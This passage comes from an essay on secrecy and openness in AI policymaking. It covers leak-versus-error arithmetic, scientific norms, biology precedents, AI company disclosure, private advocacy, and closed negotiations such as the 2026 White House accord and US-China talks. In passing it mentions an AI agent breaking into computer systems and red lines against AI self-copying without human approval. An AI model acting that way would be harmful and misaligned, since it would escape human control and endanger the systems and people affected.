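If careful readers each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking, going from five readers to twenty raises the chance of catching the error by 47 percentage points and the chance of a leak by 13. Going from twenty to fifty raises them by about 12 and 21 points. The chance of catching the error levels off sooner than the chance of a leak because twenty readers are already unlikely to miss the error.

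How many people should read a private draft depends on how bad a leak would be. If a leak would do as much harm as the uncaught error, extra readers are worth having up to about 25. If it would do a tenth of the harm, the number rises to about 49. If it would do ten times the harm, adding even the first reader would do as much expected harm as good. The percentages behind these numbers are invented, and real harms are hard to put on one scale, but the comparison suggests why a single rule for all strategy research would be a mistake. A leaked draft about how to steal an AI model might be a disaster. A leak of the five researchers' draft about a reporting rule would have caused only some embarrassment, so by this reasoning they should have shown it to anyone willing to read it.

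Someone also has to recognise the valid objection. If each of fifty readers has a 10 per cent chance of raising a mistaken objection, the authors can expect about five mistaken ones. A small team may not have time to answer them all properly, and may dismiss the valid one along with the rest.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that readers notice errors independently. Suppose the fifty readers belong to five schools of thought, and everyone in a school notices or misses the same things. The fifty then count as only five readers, and the chance of catching the error falls back to 41 per cent. If everybody shares the mistaken assumption, *p* is zero, and so is the chance of catching the error, however large *n* becomes. This may have happened with the documents that Wei Dai saw. A governance researcher could have sent such a draft to every colleague in the network without finding one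 who questioned whether safe, competitive AI was possible.

Shared habits also affect leaks, in a way the group is likely to welcome. If members are careful or careless together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula predicts for the same individual odds. A like-minded group may therefore have few leaks and few objections. To its members, both look like signs that things are going well, but the lack of objections is poor evidence that the draft is right.

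A draft posted online may have few readers. If only three friends of the author read it, it has had less scrutiny than a private draft sent to twenty people who disagree with each other. Researchers who want to catch errors would do better to look for a few critics who reject their assumptions than to count downloads.

### Openness as a scientific norm

Scientists considered these questions long before AI strategists did. In a 1942 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science. One, which he called "communism", holds that discoveries belong to the whole community. Discoverers get recognition but have no right to keep their findings to themselves, and Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". He mentioned Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left important work unpublished. Another norm, organised scepticism, requires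 scientists to examine claims critically whoever makes them, which they can hardly do with claims they haven't seen.

Merton was writing about findings. His account does not require a laboratory to open its meetings to outsiders, and scientists routinely work on ideas in private and publish them later. Some value privacy more than his norms suggest. Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists studying the Apollo moon rocks and reported in 1974 that they also saw benefits in secrecy, such as avoiding disputes over who had discovered what.

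The philosopher Helen Longino offers a stronger argument for including outsiders. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that evidence supports a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. Ten years without a serious accident might show that a technology is safe, or only that nobody has yet built the dangerous version. People's conclusions depend on what they already believe about the technology, and people who share a belief tend not to notice that it is an assumption. Longino concludes that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals, and that it depends on criticism from people who start from different assumptions.

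She sets four conditions for this kind of criticism to work. A community must have recognised places for criticism, and must change its views in response over time. Critics and authors must share some standards they can appeal to. Intellectual authority must be reasonably equal, so that a claim doesn't win just because a powerful person made it.

A private Google document with comments in the margin can meet some of Longino's conditions fairly well, because it gives people a place to criticise and its authors may change their minds more readily than they would in print. It does badly on equality, because whoever controls the invitations decides whose criticism counts. A public forum can fail for a similar reason if established researchers never answer newcomers. Longino's conditions therefore don't require outsiders to watch every discussion, but people with other assumptions must get a chance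 to criticise the work while its authors can still revise it, and somebody must take the criticism seriously.

Strategy research may need criticism more than chemistry does. A chemist who relies on a mistaken method will probably find out when other laboratories fail to get the same result. Nobody can repeat a political decision in that way, so errors in strategy research have to be found through criticism instead.

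### Two closed beginnings in biology

In May 2016 about 150 scientists, lawyers and entrepreneurs met by invitation at Harvard Medical School to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals. The organisers asked them not to talk to journalists or post about the meeting on Twitter. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, declined his invitation, and he and the bioethicist Laurie Zoloth published an essay objecting to the meeting. They asked, for example, whether it would be acceptable to synthesise Einstein's genome, and if so, who could make copies and how many. They argued that people should openly discuss whether to proceed before a selected group worked out how.

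George Church, one of the organisers, said they had originally wanted an open meeting with plenty of journalists. But they had submitted their proposal to a scientific journal, which did not want publicity before publication. *Science* published the proposal about three weeks later.

If Church's account is right, the meeting was kept secret to protect a publication date, not for safety. The secrecy probably did little direct harm, since nobody could have synthesised a human genome in three weeks. But Endy and Zoloth had a good point about the agenda. An invited group was replacing the question of whether to synthesise a human genome with the question of how to do it, and people who read the proposal in June could object only to a project that already had a name, a plan and well-known supporters.

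The discussion of mirror bacteria also began in private. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and so might the organisms that normally keep bacteria in check.

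A group of 38 scientists assessed the danger of mirror bacteria and in December 2024 published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Several of them had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The group recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and thought that scientists were at least a decade away from being able to. In 2025 they and others held open meetings about what to restrict, including in Paris and Manchester.

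Their paper carried an information hazard because it publicized a possible weapon, including to people who might want one. The group evidently thought it more important to warn researchers whose ordinary work could lead there by accident. Some scientists have since worried that the alarm will hold back useful work on mirror-image molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs. Because the report includes the group's reasoning, these scientists can argue against it in detail.

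The mirror-bacteria group is a fair counterexample to Endy's claim, made at the time of the Harvard meeting, that people who need secrecy to discuss their proposed research are doing something wrong. Its members were asking whether a line of research was too dangerous to pursue. If they had announced the question before checking the biology, they might have spread a false alarm or, if the danger was real, instructions for creating it. They also recommended restraint, which is easier to reverse than a new technology if it turns out to be a mistake.

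Time helped most, though, because critics have perhaps ten years to dispute the warning before anyone could build the organism. AI policy seldom allows that much time. The researchers' sentence was in the framework within eight months of their memo, and a group that begins in private on that schedule would need to publish its reasoning in the spring.

### What AI companies publish and withhold

AI companies do much of the research that policymakers rely on, and they have become more guarded about it. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because people might use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the model in stages and published the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People disagreed about whether the caution had been sensible, but because OpenAI had stated its concern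 publicly, they could compare it with what happened.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. The company cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Either could be a good reason, but readers can't tell how much each counted, because fear of rivals and fear of terrorists would lead a company to withhold many of the same details.

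The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" ones about generative AI. One researcher there could not imagine the company now releasing work like the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Another paper was stopped, according to one employee, because it made Google's Gemini model look worse than its competitors. The delay is easy to defend as commercial self-protection, but withholding an unflattering comparison is harder to justify because customers and regulators might act on it.

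In December 2025 *Wired* reported that members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that people familiar with the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of that research. Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts. If a company publishes five accurate studies of how AI raises productivity and shelves one about lost jobs, a minister who reads all five will find no errors in them but will still get the wrong impression.

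Companies publish a good deal. They usually release a major model with a system card, a document describing the tests they ran and some of what went wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models. The following month, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* on how it trained its R1 model. But the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had changed some of the questions, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable.

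The system card a company publishes for an AI model can include test results and the company's reasons for thinking the tests sufficient. It seldom records who inside the company disagreed, or which tests the staff considered and dropped. Asking for that information would be unreasonable for most products, but it seems more reasonable when the company itself says the product could help someone carry out a serious attack and no outside inspector has seen the internal discussion.

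The timing of disclosure matters here as much as it did in biology. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its use of an AI system inside the company, but by then the pause was over. A company may have good reason to wait, since announcing a weakness before fixing it can invite people to exploit it. Late disclosure is also far better than none, because it lets outsiders ask what went wrong and watch for the same problem elsewhere. But OpenAI had to decide when it was safe to resume, and anyone outside the company who thought it resumed too early learned of the decision too late to object.

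## Private advice and closed negotiation in AI policy

Outsiders may never learn of the advice that shapes a government's AI policy, whereas they did learn of OpenAI's pause after it had ended. A co-founder of the French centre CeSIA wrote in 2026 that about 70 per cent of its work is invisible and consists of memos and letters that each go to one policymaker. He calls the centre's website a showcase that doesn't reflect the staff's daily work. He guesses that perhaps 90 per cent of policy work inside administrations is invisible too.

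### From useful assistant to trusted adviser

Insider work means influencing policy through private contact with officials rather than through public argument. The co-founder says he used to arrive at meetings with urgent talking points and deliver them regardless of what the official needed. He now thinks it usually works better to start as a useful assistant. In this approach, the visitor listens, finds out what the official is working on that month, and sends a short note about it, even if it isn't what she cares about most. Weeks or months later, the official has a question closer to her main concern and calls her. By then they trust each other, so she can speak more frankly and the official is more willing to listen.

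The last step is a change to an official text. CeSIA worked on the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a list of questions that companies answer publicly. The G7 governments started the framework, and OECD staff run it. The co-founder says CeSIA made sure the list included questions about protecting whistleblowers and about when a severe risk becomes unreasonable. Anyone can read those questions, but a reader would not know that CeSIA influenced them.

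He prefers this to public campaigning because, he says, perhaps three or four people in the French executive matter for AI policy, and they all know each other. In parliament, by contrast, a campaigner who annoys one member can try hundreds of others. France also has a powerful president, and much of its AI law comes from Brussels. He therefore thinks one well-briefed cabinet adviser is worth far more than one well-briefed member of parliament, though he doesn't claim that this holds in every country.

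A good memo also gives the official political cover, perhaps by showing that another official document already uses the same wording, so she can safely support the measure. This suggests that a private memo could influence officials who never read it. Once a sentence is in the Hiroshima questions, an adviser in another capital can cite it as established international language, and the official there may not know that it began as one organisation's suggestion.

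### What private advice lacks

A critic who works in the French AI field replied that work done out of public view has no process for correcting its mistakes. Outsiders don't criticise a bad private memo as they would a bad newspaper article, and its author's reputation may not suffer, so the next memo may be no better. If only three or four officials matter and one organisation wastes their time, they may also stop listening to everyone else who works on AI risk, and the others won't know why.

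Earlier in the exchange, the same critic had doubted how much credit CeSIA deserved. The co-founder answered that the public can check, or soon will be able to check, the results he attributes to it, such as particular amendments to the Hiroshima questions. Public results also allow some correction, since outsiders can judge whether a question about whistleblowers is a good one. But outsiders can't judge advice that officials rejected or advice that led them to leave something out, and the worst mistakes may be in either.

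The same critic thought that private advice encourages flattery. An adviser who depends on an official's goodwill has a reason not to raise anything disturbing, so she may slow change that she hoped to speed up. The co-founder had already written that an adviser must at some point say what she believes or risk becoming a sycophant. But the time will rarely seem right. Holding back at one meeting makes an invitation to the next more likely, and she can always tell herself that she is saving her influence for something important.

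Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has criticised one of the co-founder's main measures of success, which is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour points out that officials tend to cite language they already found acceptable, so a high count may show that the ministry has shaped the organisation. Suppose a centre makes ten recommendations and a ministry adopts four, three of which it would have adopted anyway. The centre counts four successes, although it changed only one decision. If it then stops making the kind of recommendation the ministry rejected, it will score better the next year but may have no effect on policy.

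The critic wanted advisers to do as much insider work as before, but to explain openly what they think and why, so that officials trust them for being right rather than convenient. An organisation could do much of this while keeping its meetings closed, for instance by publishing its general position and giving officials the same arguments in private.

ControlAI comes closer to that model. Its staff have reported briefing more than 140 British lawmakers, and it plans to make the government act by persuading enough of them, with enough public support. The briefings are private, but ControlAI differs from CeSIA in that it publishes what it asks for, makes much the same case to many people, and invites lawmakers to sign a public statement. A company that disagrees can therefore answer the argument without having attended a briefing, and voters can ask a lawmaker why she signed.

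The co-founder fairly replies that signing a statement is easier than changing a rule, and that people with real power often can't sign one. He adds that campaigners who hold out for a moratorium may neglect modest measures that could pass now, such as compulsory incident reports. He also concedes that access to a cabinet can end at the next election, while public support lasts longer, and that pressure from campaigners may have helped insiders gain access. Nobody has measured which method achieves more. The evidence on both sides comes mainly from people describing their own work, and private work is harder to check.

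### Four processes, stage by stage

An adviser's memo is almost completely hidden from the public, but most closed policymaking has some stages that the public can see. The table shows what the general public could see at each of the six stages in four attempts to make AI policy between 2022 and 2026.

| Stage | US Senate forums, 2023 | Council of Europe convention, 2022–24 | EU code of practice, 2024–25 | White House accord, 2026 |
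|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | A topic for each forum | Successive drafts | Topics set by the AI Act; three drafts | Only what the finished page implies |
| Membership | Guest lists | Participating states and observers | Chairs by name; other participants in general terms | Signatories and many of the guests |
| Evidence | Guests' written statements | Some of the observers' comments | A summary of the first consultation | None with the text |
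| Discussion | Nothing beyond what people said afterwards | Nothing from the drafting group | Little from the meetings with companies | Remarks around the signing |
| Decision | A roadmap | The treaty | The code | One page |
| Reasons | In general terms | An explanatory report | Some, in the code and notes on the drafts | A few sentences |

All four processes published a result, and three also published a fair amount along the way. The discussion row is the emptiest, as defenders of closed deliberation would want. But people who objected to these processes usually complained that somebody else could speak, and seldom just that they couldn't listen.

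### The Senate's guests

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine AI Insight Forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates attended the first, along with trade unionists, civil rights leaders and researchers. The organisers closed the forums to the press and the public. Other senators could attend, but at the first forum they had to submit questions in writing.

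Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that billionaires were lobbying Congress behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked why the Senate would invite the biggest companies to advise it and then shut the public out. The federal law on advisory committees did not require the Senate to admit the public, because it covers groups that advise the executive branch.

Schumer argued that people would speak more frankly without cameras, and that Senate committees would continue to hold public hearings. At one such hearing, the day before the first forum, the president of Microsoft and the chief scientist of Nvidia answered senators' questions about AI legislation. A defender of deliberative systems could reasonably say that the forums were one closed part of a fairly open process.

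The forums' results were hard to trace, however. After the first, Schumer told reporters that he had asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI and that everyone had raised a hand. A chief executive who wants a light reporting duty and a campaigner who wants licences could both agree to that. Outsiders needed to know how participants disagreed when somebody proposed a particular rule.

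In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and development, and left most questions about regulation to the committees. A group of civil society organisations replied with a "shadow report", which argued that the roadmap was detailed about money and vague about protecting people. The written statements on Schumer's website showed what each guest had asked for, but not why the request for research money became a specific figure while other requests became suggestions that a committee might consider.

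### The treaty's drafting group

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began negotiating a treaty on AI in 2022. Countries from outside Europe also took part, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and civil society groups attended as observers. In January 2023 the negotiating committee moved the drafting to a smaller group open only to states that might sign. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it didn't want to reveal its negotiating positions to people who didn't represent a country.

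The observers kept their seats in the full committee, where they could comment on texts that governments had already discussed. Several protested the closed talks. They were better placed than most critics of closed talks, because the organisation published drafts while governments could still change them. They knew governments had not yet settled whether the treaty would bind private companies or only public authorities. In early 2024 dozens of organisations signed an open letter urging governments not to exempt companies.

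They got part of what they wanted. The treaty that governments adopted in May 2024 covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but may either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take other measures. The treaty largely excludes national security.

Published drafts thus made it possible to argue in time, which the public couldn't do in the case of the Belgian negotiators' federal district. But the observers couldn't answer a particular government's reason for wanting the exemption, since they didn't hear it. If a delegation said that its legislature would never ratify a treaty binding companies, someone who knew that legislature might have disputed the prediction.

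### The companies' workshops in Brussels

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. A code of practice was to supply the details. Companies don't have to sign it, but following it is a convenient way to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts chaired the drafting, which involved nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and rights holders such as publishers. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared in July 2025.

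This process was very open compared with the other three. The main complaint was about separate workshops where the chairs met the model providers. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, argued that the workshops gave the largest companies privileged access, while everyone else was limited to written comments and crowded online meetings. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the third draft itself, because it made assessing several risks, including some to fundamental rights, optional for companies.

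The companies knew things the chairs needed to know, such as whether a proposed test takes two days or two months, and a company may be unwilling to share this in front of its rivals. But a company that can explain in a workshop what is feasible can also say there what it will refuse to sign. That was a real threat because the code was voluntary. Meta eventually refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Digital rights groups could make no comparable threat because their signatures weren't needed.

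A general weakness of voluntary rules is that officials give private meetings to the participants who can walk away, because those are the participants they most need to keep. Opening the workshops wouldn't have removed that advantage, but a record of what the companies asked for would have let others judge whether a draft was changed to fix a technical problem or because a company refused to accept it. The last four months were the hardest to follow because the chairs published no further full draft between March and July, so most participants first saw the final wording when the public did.

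### The accord and the unpublished framework

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was also voluntary, and much shorter. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD. Readers can't tell from the single page whether they disliked its terms or hadn't been asked to sign.

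Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The signatories wrote that these steps would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

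The auditors' reports, however, go to the board committee, so the public is supposed to gain confidence from knowing that a check exists. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), some commentators have questioned how strict and clear the controls are.

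More detail came on 3 December, after officials met the signatories to discuss putting the accord into practice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House announced:

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place;
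- by the same day, it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates help outsiders, because a journalist can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. They help less in judging the standards, because the companies are to write their own. As with the accord, officials met with the regulated companies, and the White House then issued a statement about what they had agreed.

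The accord may matter most as a starting point for later rules. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day. A legislator who takes up that suggestion in 2028 would start from standards that six companies had already tried and found tolerable. She could choose something else, but she might not know what the companies had considered and dropped. People outside the industry have one way to contribute, through the "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

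An earlier arrangement was a clearer example of the closed policymaking that critics object to. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable AI models before release. In early August the administration presented the framework to a group of leading companies at the White House and said it did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of its contents from unnamed sources and other press reports. Companies could hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework apparently covered closed models that had state-of-the-art abilities and posed a national security risk, but one source said neither criterion was clearly defined.

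In this case, even the resulting framework was secret, including the list of "trusted partners" who would get early access to the most powerful models. Small developers could not tell whether the framework covered them. Nolan describes two opposite worries about leaving out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The makers of these models might gain by avoiding the review, or might lose customers who preferred models that the government had examined. Without the text, neither the companies nor their critics could tell which outcome was more likely.

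On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release the White House AI framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that a rulebook known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law.

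This is close to Gutmann and Thompson's proposal to make the rule public and withhold only sensitive details. The administration could answer that developers would use a published threshold to stay just below it, and that an adversary could learn from a published test which abilities worry the government. The June order had allowed officials to classify the process for deciding which models count. These risks are reasons to withhold a test or threshold, but they don't seem to justify hiding which kinds of company the framework covers, who runs the review, or who gets early access.

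### Asking the public and weighing the answers in private

Governments that want a wider range of views usually hold a consultation. Anyone may send in comments, and officials then decide in private what to do with them. Because outsiders can't see how officials weigh the comments, they may be unable to tell a sincere consultation from a formality.

The best international evidence is a few years old. In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) looked at 68 countries and the European Union to see how governments had prepared their national AI strategies, which set out priorities for research, investment and regulation. By October 2022, 43 of the 69 had a strategy. Of those 43, only 18 had tried to engage their citizens in writing it, 13 had issued an open invitation to comment, and four (Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay) had shown how the comments changed the text.

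Few people answered the invitations, and most who did already knew a lot about AI. Aaronson and Zable blame governments for making little effort to encourage anyone else. They also acknowledge that people have limited time and tend to spend it on a few issues they care about, which may not include a national AI strategy. Both explanations are probably true. Better advertising might reach people who hadn't heard of the consultation, but it won't do much to draw in those who would rather spend their time on something else.

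The figure of four countries counts governments that left evidence of having listened. A ministry could have rewritten a chapter because of one good letter and never mentioned it, and a ministry that lists its changes may have already planned them. Even the four are not obviously models. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, studied the consultations in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, two of which are among the four, and judged them inadequate. Officials had asked for comments too late and had relied on email and online platforms, which left out people without internet access.

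Canada had the opposite problem in October 2025, when its government consulted the public about a new AI strategy and received about 64,600 responses. It used AI models to help summarise them. One official spending a minute on each response would need about 27 working weeks to read them all.

A summary by an AI model adds another layer between the people who write responses and the people who decide. The model will probably be good at reporting what thousands of people said, but the objection that matters may come from only a few, as it did when the hospital in Chicago chose its site. Suppose one response in a thousand raises such an objection, or about 65 of the 64,600. If the model leaves it out and officials check the summary by reading 500 responses at random, they have about a 39 per cent chance of finding it. Human summarisers miss things too, and a tired official may be worse than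 the model. But if the government published the responses, with names removed where people wanted that, anyone could look for what the summary had missed.

### The case for closed negotiations

The negotiators deserve a defense, because most of the objections so far come from people who were not trying to reach an agreement. Unlike people commenting on a strategy, negotiators must produce a text that every party will sign, and their offers are usually conditional. Suppose American officials offered to describe how their laboratories test whether models can help with biological weapons, on the condition that China name a duty officer who could answer a call about an AI incident at any hour. If the American part of the offer became public before China accepted the condition, critics in Washington would attack it as a gift, and Chinese negotiators could treat it as a concession already made.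 That risk would give the Americans good reason not to make the offer.

The subject of talks about AI incidents is also sensitive. An official who explains how an AI agent broke into a computer system may be describing a weakness that other systems still have. Even a question can reveal what the person asking is worried about. Both governments have audiences at home that may punish any sign of softness towards the other, so public talks might consist largely of statements for those audiences.

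For such reasons, much of the contact between American and Chinese experts on AI safety has been unofficial. In these talks, which diplomats call track two, former officials and others outside government discuss what serving officials can't yet propose. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, without any public announcement. Participants can suggest ideas that their governments may later disown, and no minister has to explain the ones that fail.

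Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, also brings together Chinese and Western scientists, but it publishes a signed statement after its meetings. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Readers can't see who argued for weaker wording, but they can read what the signatories agreed on and dispute it. That seems open enough, since the signatories have no power to bind anyone.

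It is hard to say what these dialogues have achieved, for the same reason that CeSIA's influence is hard to measure. If an idea from a private meeting appears in an official agreement two years later, the officials may have got it from the meeting or thought of it themselves.

### What Washington and Beijing have published

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a dialogue on AI that was, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first within the two countries' trade consultations. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a further round in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

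The public knew from this that the talks existed, roughly what they were about and when the next round would be. That made them a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, which gives outsiders something to ask about. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks who would be at each end of the line and whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. If an AI agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, the channel would help only if both sides had already agreed that such a break-in counted as an incident.

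On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an agreement about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

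A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle on its own would clearly break the first version of the agreement. The second version might allow it, since attacking one vehicle is hardly a major operation. It is also unclear what involvement means, because an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in the morning is in some sense involved in every strike that day. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, which is broader than either version and doesn't mention military operations. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by late November how the agreement would work.

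The negotiators' reasons for privacy apply to offers and half-formed ideas, and they mostly lapse once the parties have agreed. An agreement to restrain weapons also works better when people know its terms, because commanders on both sides have to follow it, each government has to be able to say when the other has broken it, and other countries might copy it. Some vagueness is still defensible, since two rivals may be able to agree on a loose principle when they couldn't agree on a definition, and a loose principle may lead to a better one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considered anything like an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But if the agreement is only a loose principle, the governments should tell the public so, rather than leave people to work it out by comparing two sentences in a television interview.

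The choice of forum may matter as well. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also manage the trade relationship, have been setting up the dialogue. The United States tightened its rules on China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. He may be right, and officials who already know each other can probably set up a channel faster than strangers could. But when the same few people handle chips, tariffs and AI safety, they could trade a concession on one for another, and someone who reads only the published outcome on safety couldn't tell whether they had.

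## Safeguards that can replace open proceedings

Defenders of closed deliberation rely on safeguards such as inspectors and the later release of records to serve the four purposes of open proceedings: giving people a justification they can judge, someone to hold to account, a chance to object in time, and a way to find mistakes. For example, an inspector who had sat in on the talks between Washington and Beijing would know whether anyone traded a concession on chips for one on safety, and so would a historian who read the record once the governments opened it.

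An invented case helps show what each safeguard does. A government asks twelve people to draft thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities, meaning test results at which a developer must add protections before releasing a model. Five members work for AI companies, four are security specialists, two are civil servants and one is a law professor. They choose a test of hacking ability with twenty simulated break-ins, and after four months they set the threshold at eight successful break-ins. Two of the security specialists wanted five, and an engineer from one of the companies wanted twelve. The companies have told the group in confidence that their best unreleased model manages seven.

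A threshold of eight may be right, but it is also the lowest that lets every company carry on as before, and someone who sees only the published threshold can't know that.

### Reasons, dissents and names

A group that deliberates in private could publish its reasons, the options it rejected, and any dissents. The US Supreme Court does roughly this. The justices discuss cases with nobody else in the room, then publish an opinion and any dissents, usually signed. The Court of Justice of the European Union also deliberates in secret but issues a single judgment, so readers can't tell whether the judges agreed.

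In the thresholds case, the group might explain that an ordinary criminal gang can already manage the seven easiest break-ins, so a model becomes a new danger only at the eighth. It would add that two members preferred a threshold of five because a model lets one person run a hundred attacks at once. The public can then judge this reasoning and help correct mistakes. For example, a police investigator who has seen gangs manage the ninth break-in can write in to say so.

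But the participants write the list of rejected options themselves, and they won't include an idea they dropped when the chair frowned at it. The two dissenters might also agree to keep quiet in return for a stricter threshold on biological weapons.

Experts can't always explain why they are right. In an essay for the Independent Institute, the philosopher Jimmy Alfonso Licon cites C. Thi Nguyen's argument that experts act on trained intuitions they can't turn into tidy public arguments. If they must give reasons anyway, they may make some up, or do only what they can explain to a layperson. A security specialist with twenty years' experience might be confident that five is the right threshold but still agree to eight, because eight is easier to justify.

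A list of participants, with their employers and funders, helps mainly with accountability. Readers would learn that five of the twelve work for companies that have to pass the test, but not what those five did or how far to discount their advice. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, who in some cases earned more if the guess was high. When advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

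### Who gets a seat

A government can also try to represent the excluded public within the group, by balancing its membership or choosing members by lot. This substitutes for letting people object themselves, since someone like them is there to do it. Balance requires somebody to decide which viewpoints count, and American judges have found no usable standard for that. Choosing by lot prevents organisers from picking members and companies from suggesting them.

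A group of twelve chosen by lottery may include nobody from a minority. If the minority makes up a tenth of the population, the chance of this is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. If it makes up a twentieth, the chance is 54 per cent. A random assembly of about 160, the size used in British Columbia, would almost certainly include at least one member of the larger minority. Organisers can reserve seats by age, sex or region, but they can only do this for differences they have thought of.

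People chosen by lot would also know little about break-ins, so they would depend on whoever briefed them, and nobody could vote them out. The best use of a lottery here is probably to have the specialists draft and argue for the options, then let a larger random panel choose among them.

### The Chatham House Rule

Many policy meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute of international affairs that devised it in 1927. Participants may use what they heard, but they may not reveal who said it or who else was there. The engineer could admit that three of the break-ins are easier than they look, and a colleague could take that claim to an outside expert to test. This lets outsiders catch mistakes without the engineer's employer learning from the newspaper that she spoke.

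The Chatham House Rule does not improve accountability, and it interferes with other safeguards. Applied strictly, it forbids publishing the list of participants, so organisers who want to publish one have to announce an exception. The rule also protects anonymity poorly in a small group. If only one of twelve participants is a lawyer, everyone will guess who made the remark about liability. A lobbyist can tell the minister that "people in the group" found a proposal rather strict, and a member who remembers that only one person thought so can't name him.

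### Records that open later

A record released after a fixed delay lets people eventually hold the participants to account and correct later decisions, but it can't help anyone object beforehand. These benefits shrink as the delay grows. James Madison's notes, the fullest account of the American constitutional convention, were published in 1840, 53 years after the convention, when every delegate was dead. The historian Mary Sarah Bilder has shown that Madison also kept revising the notes for decades.

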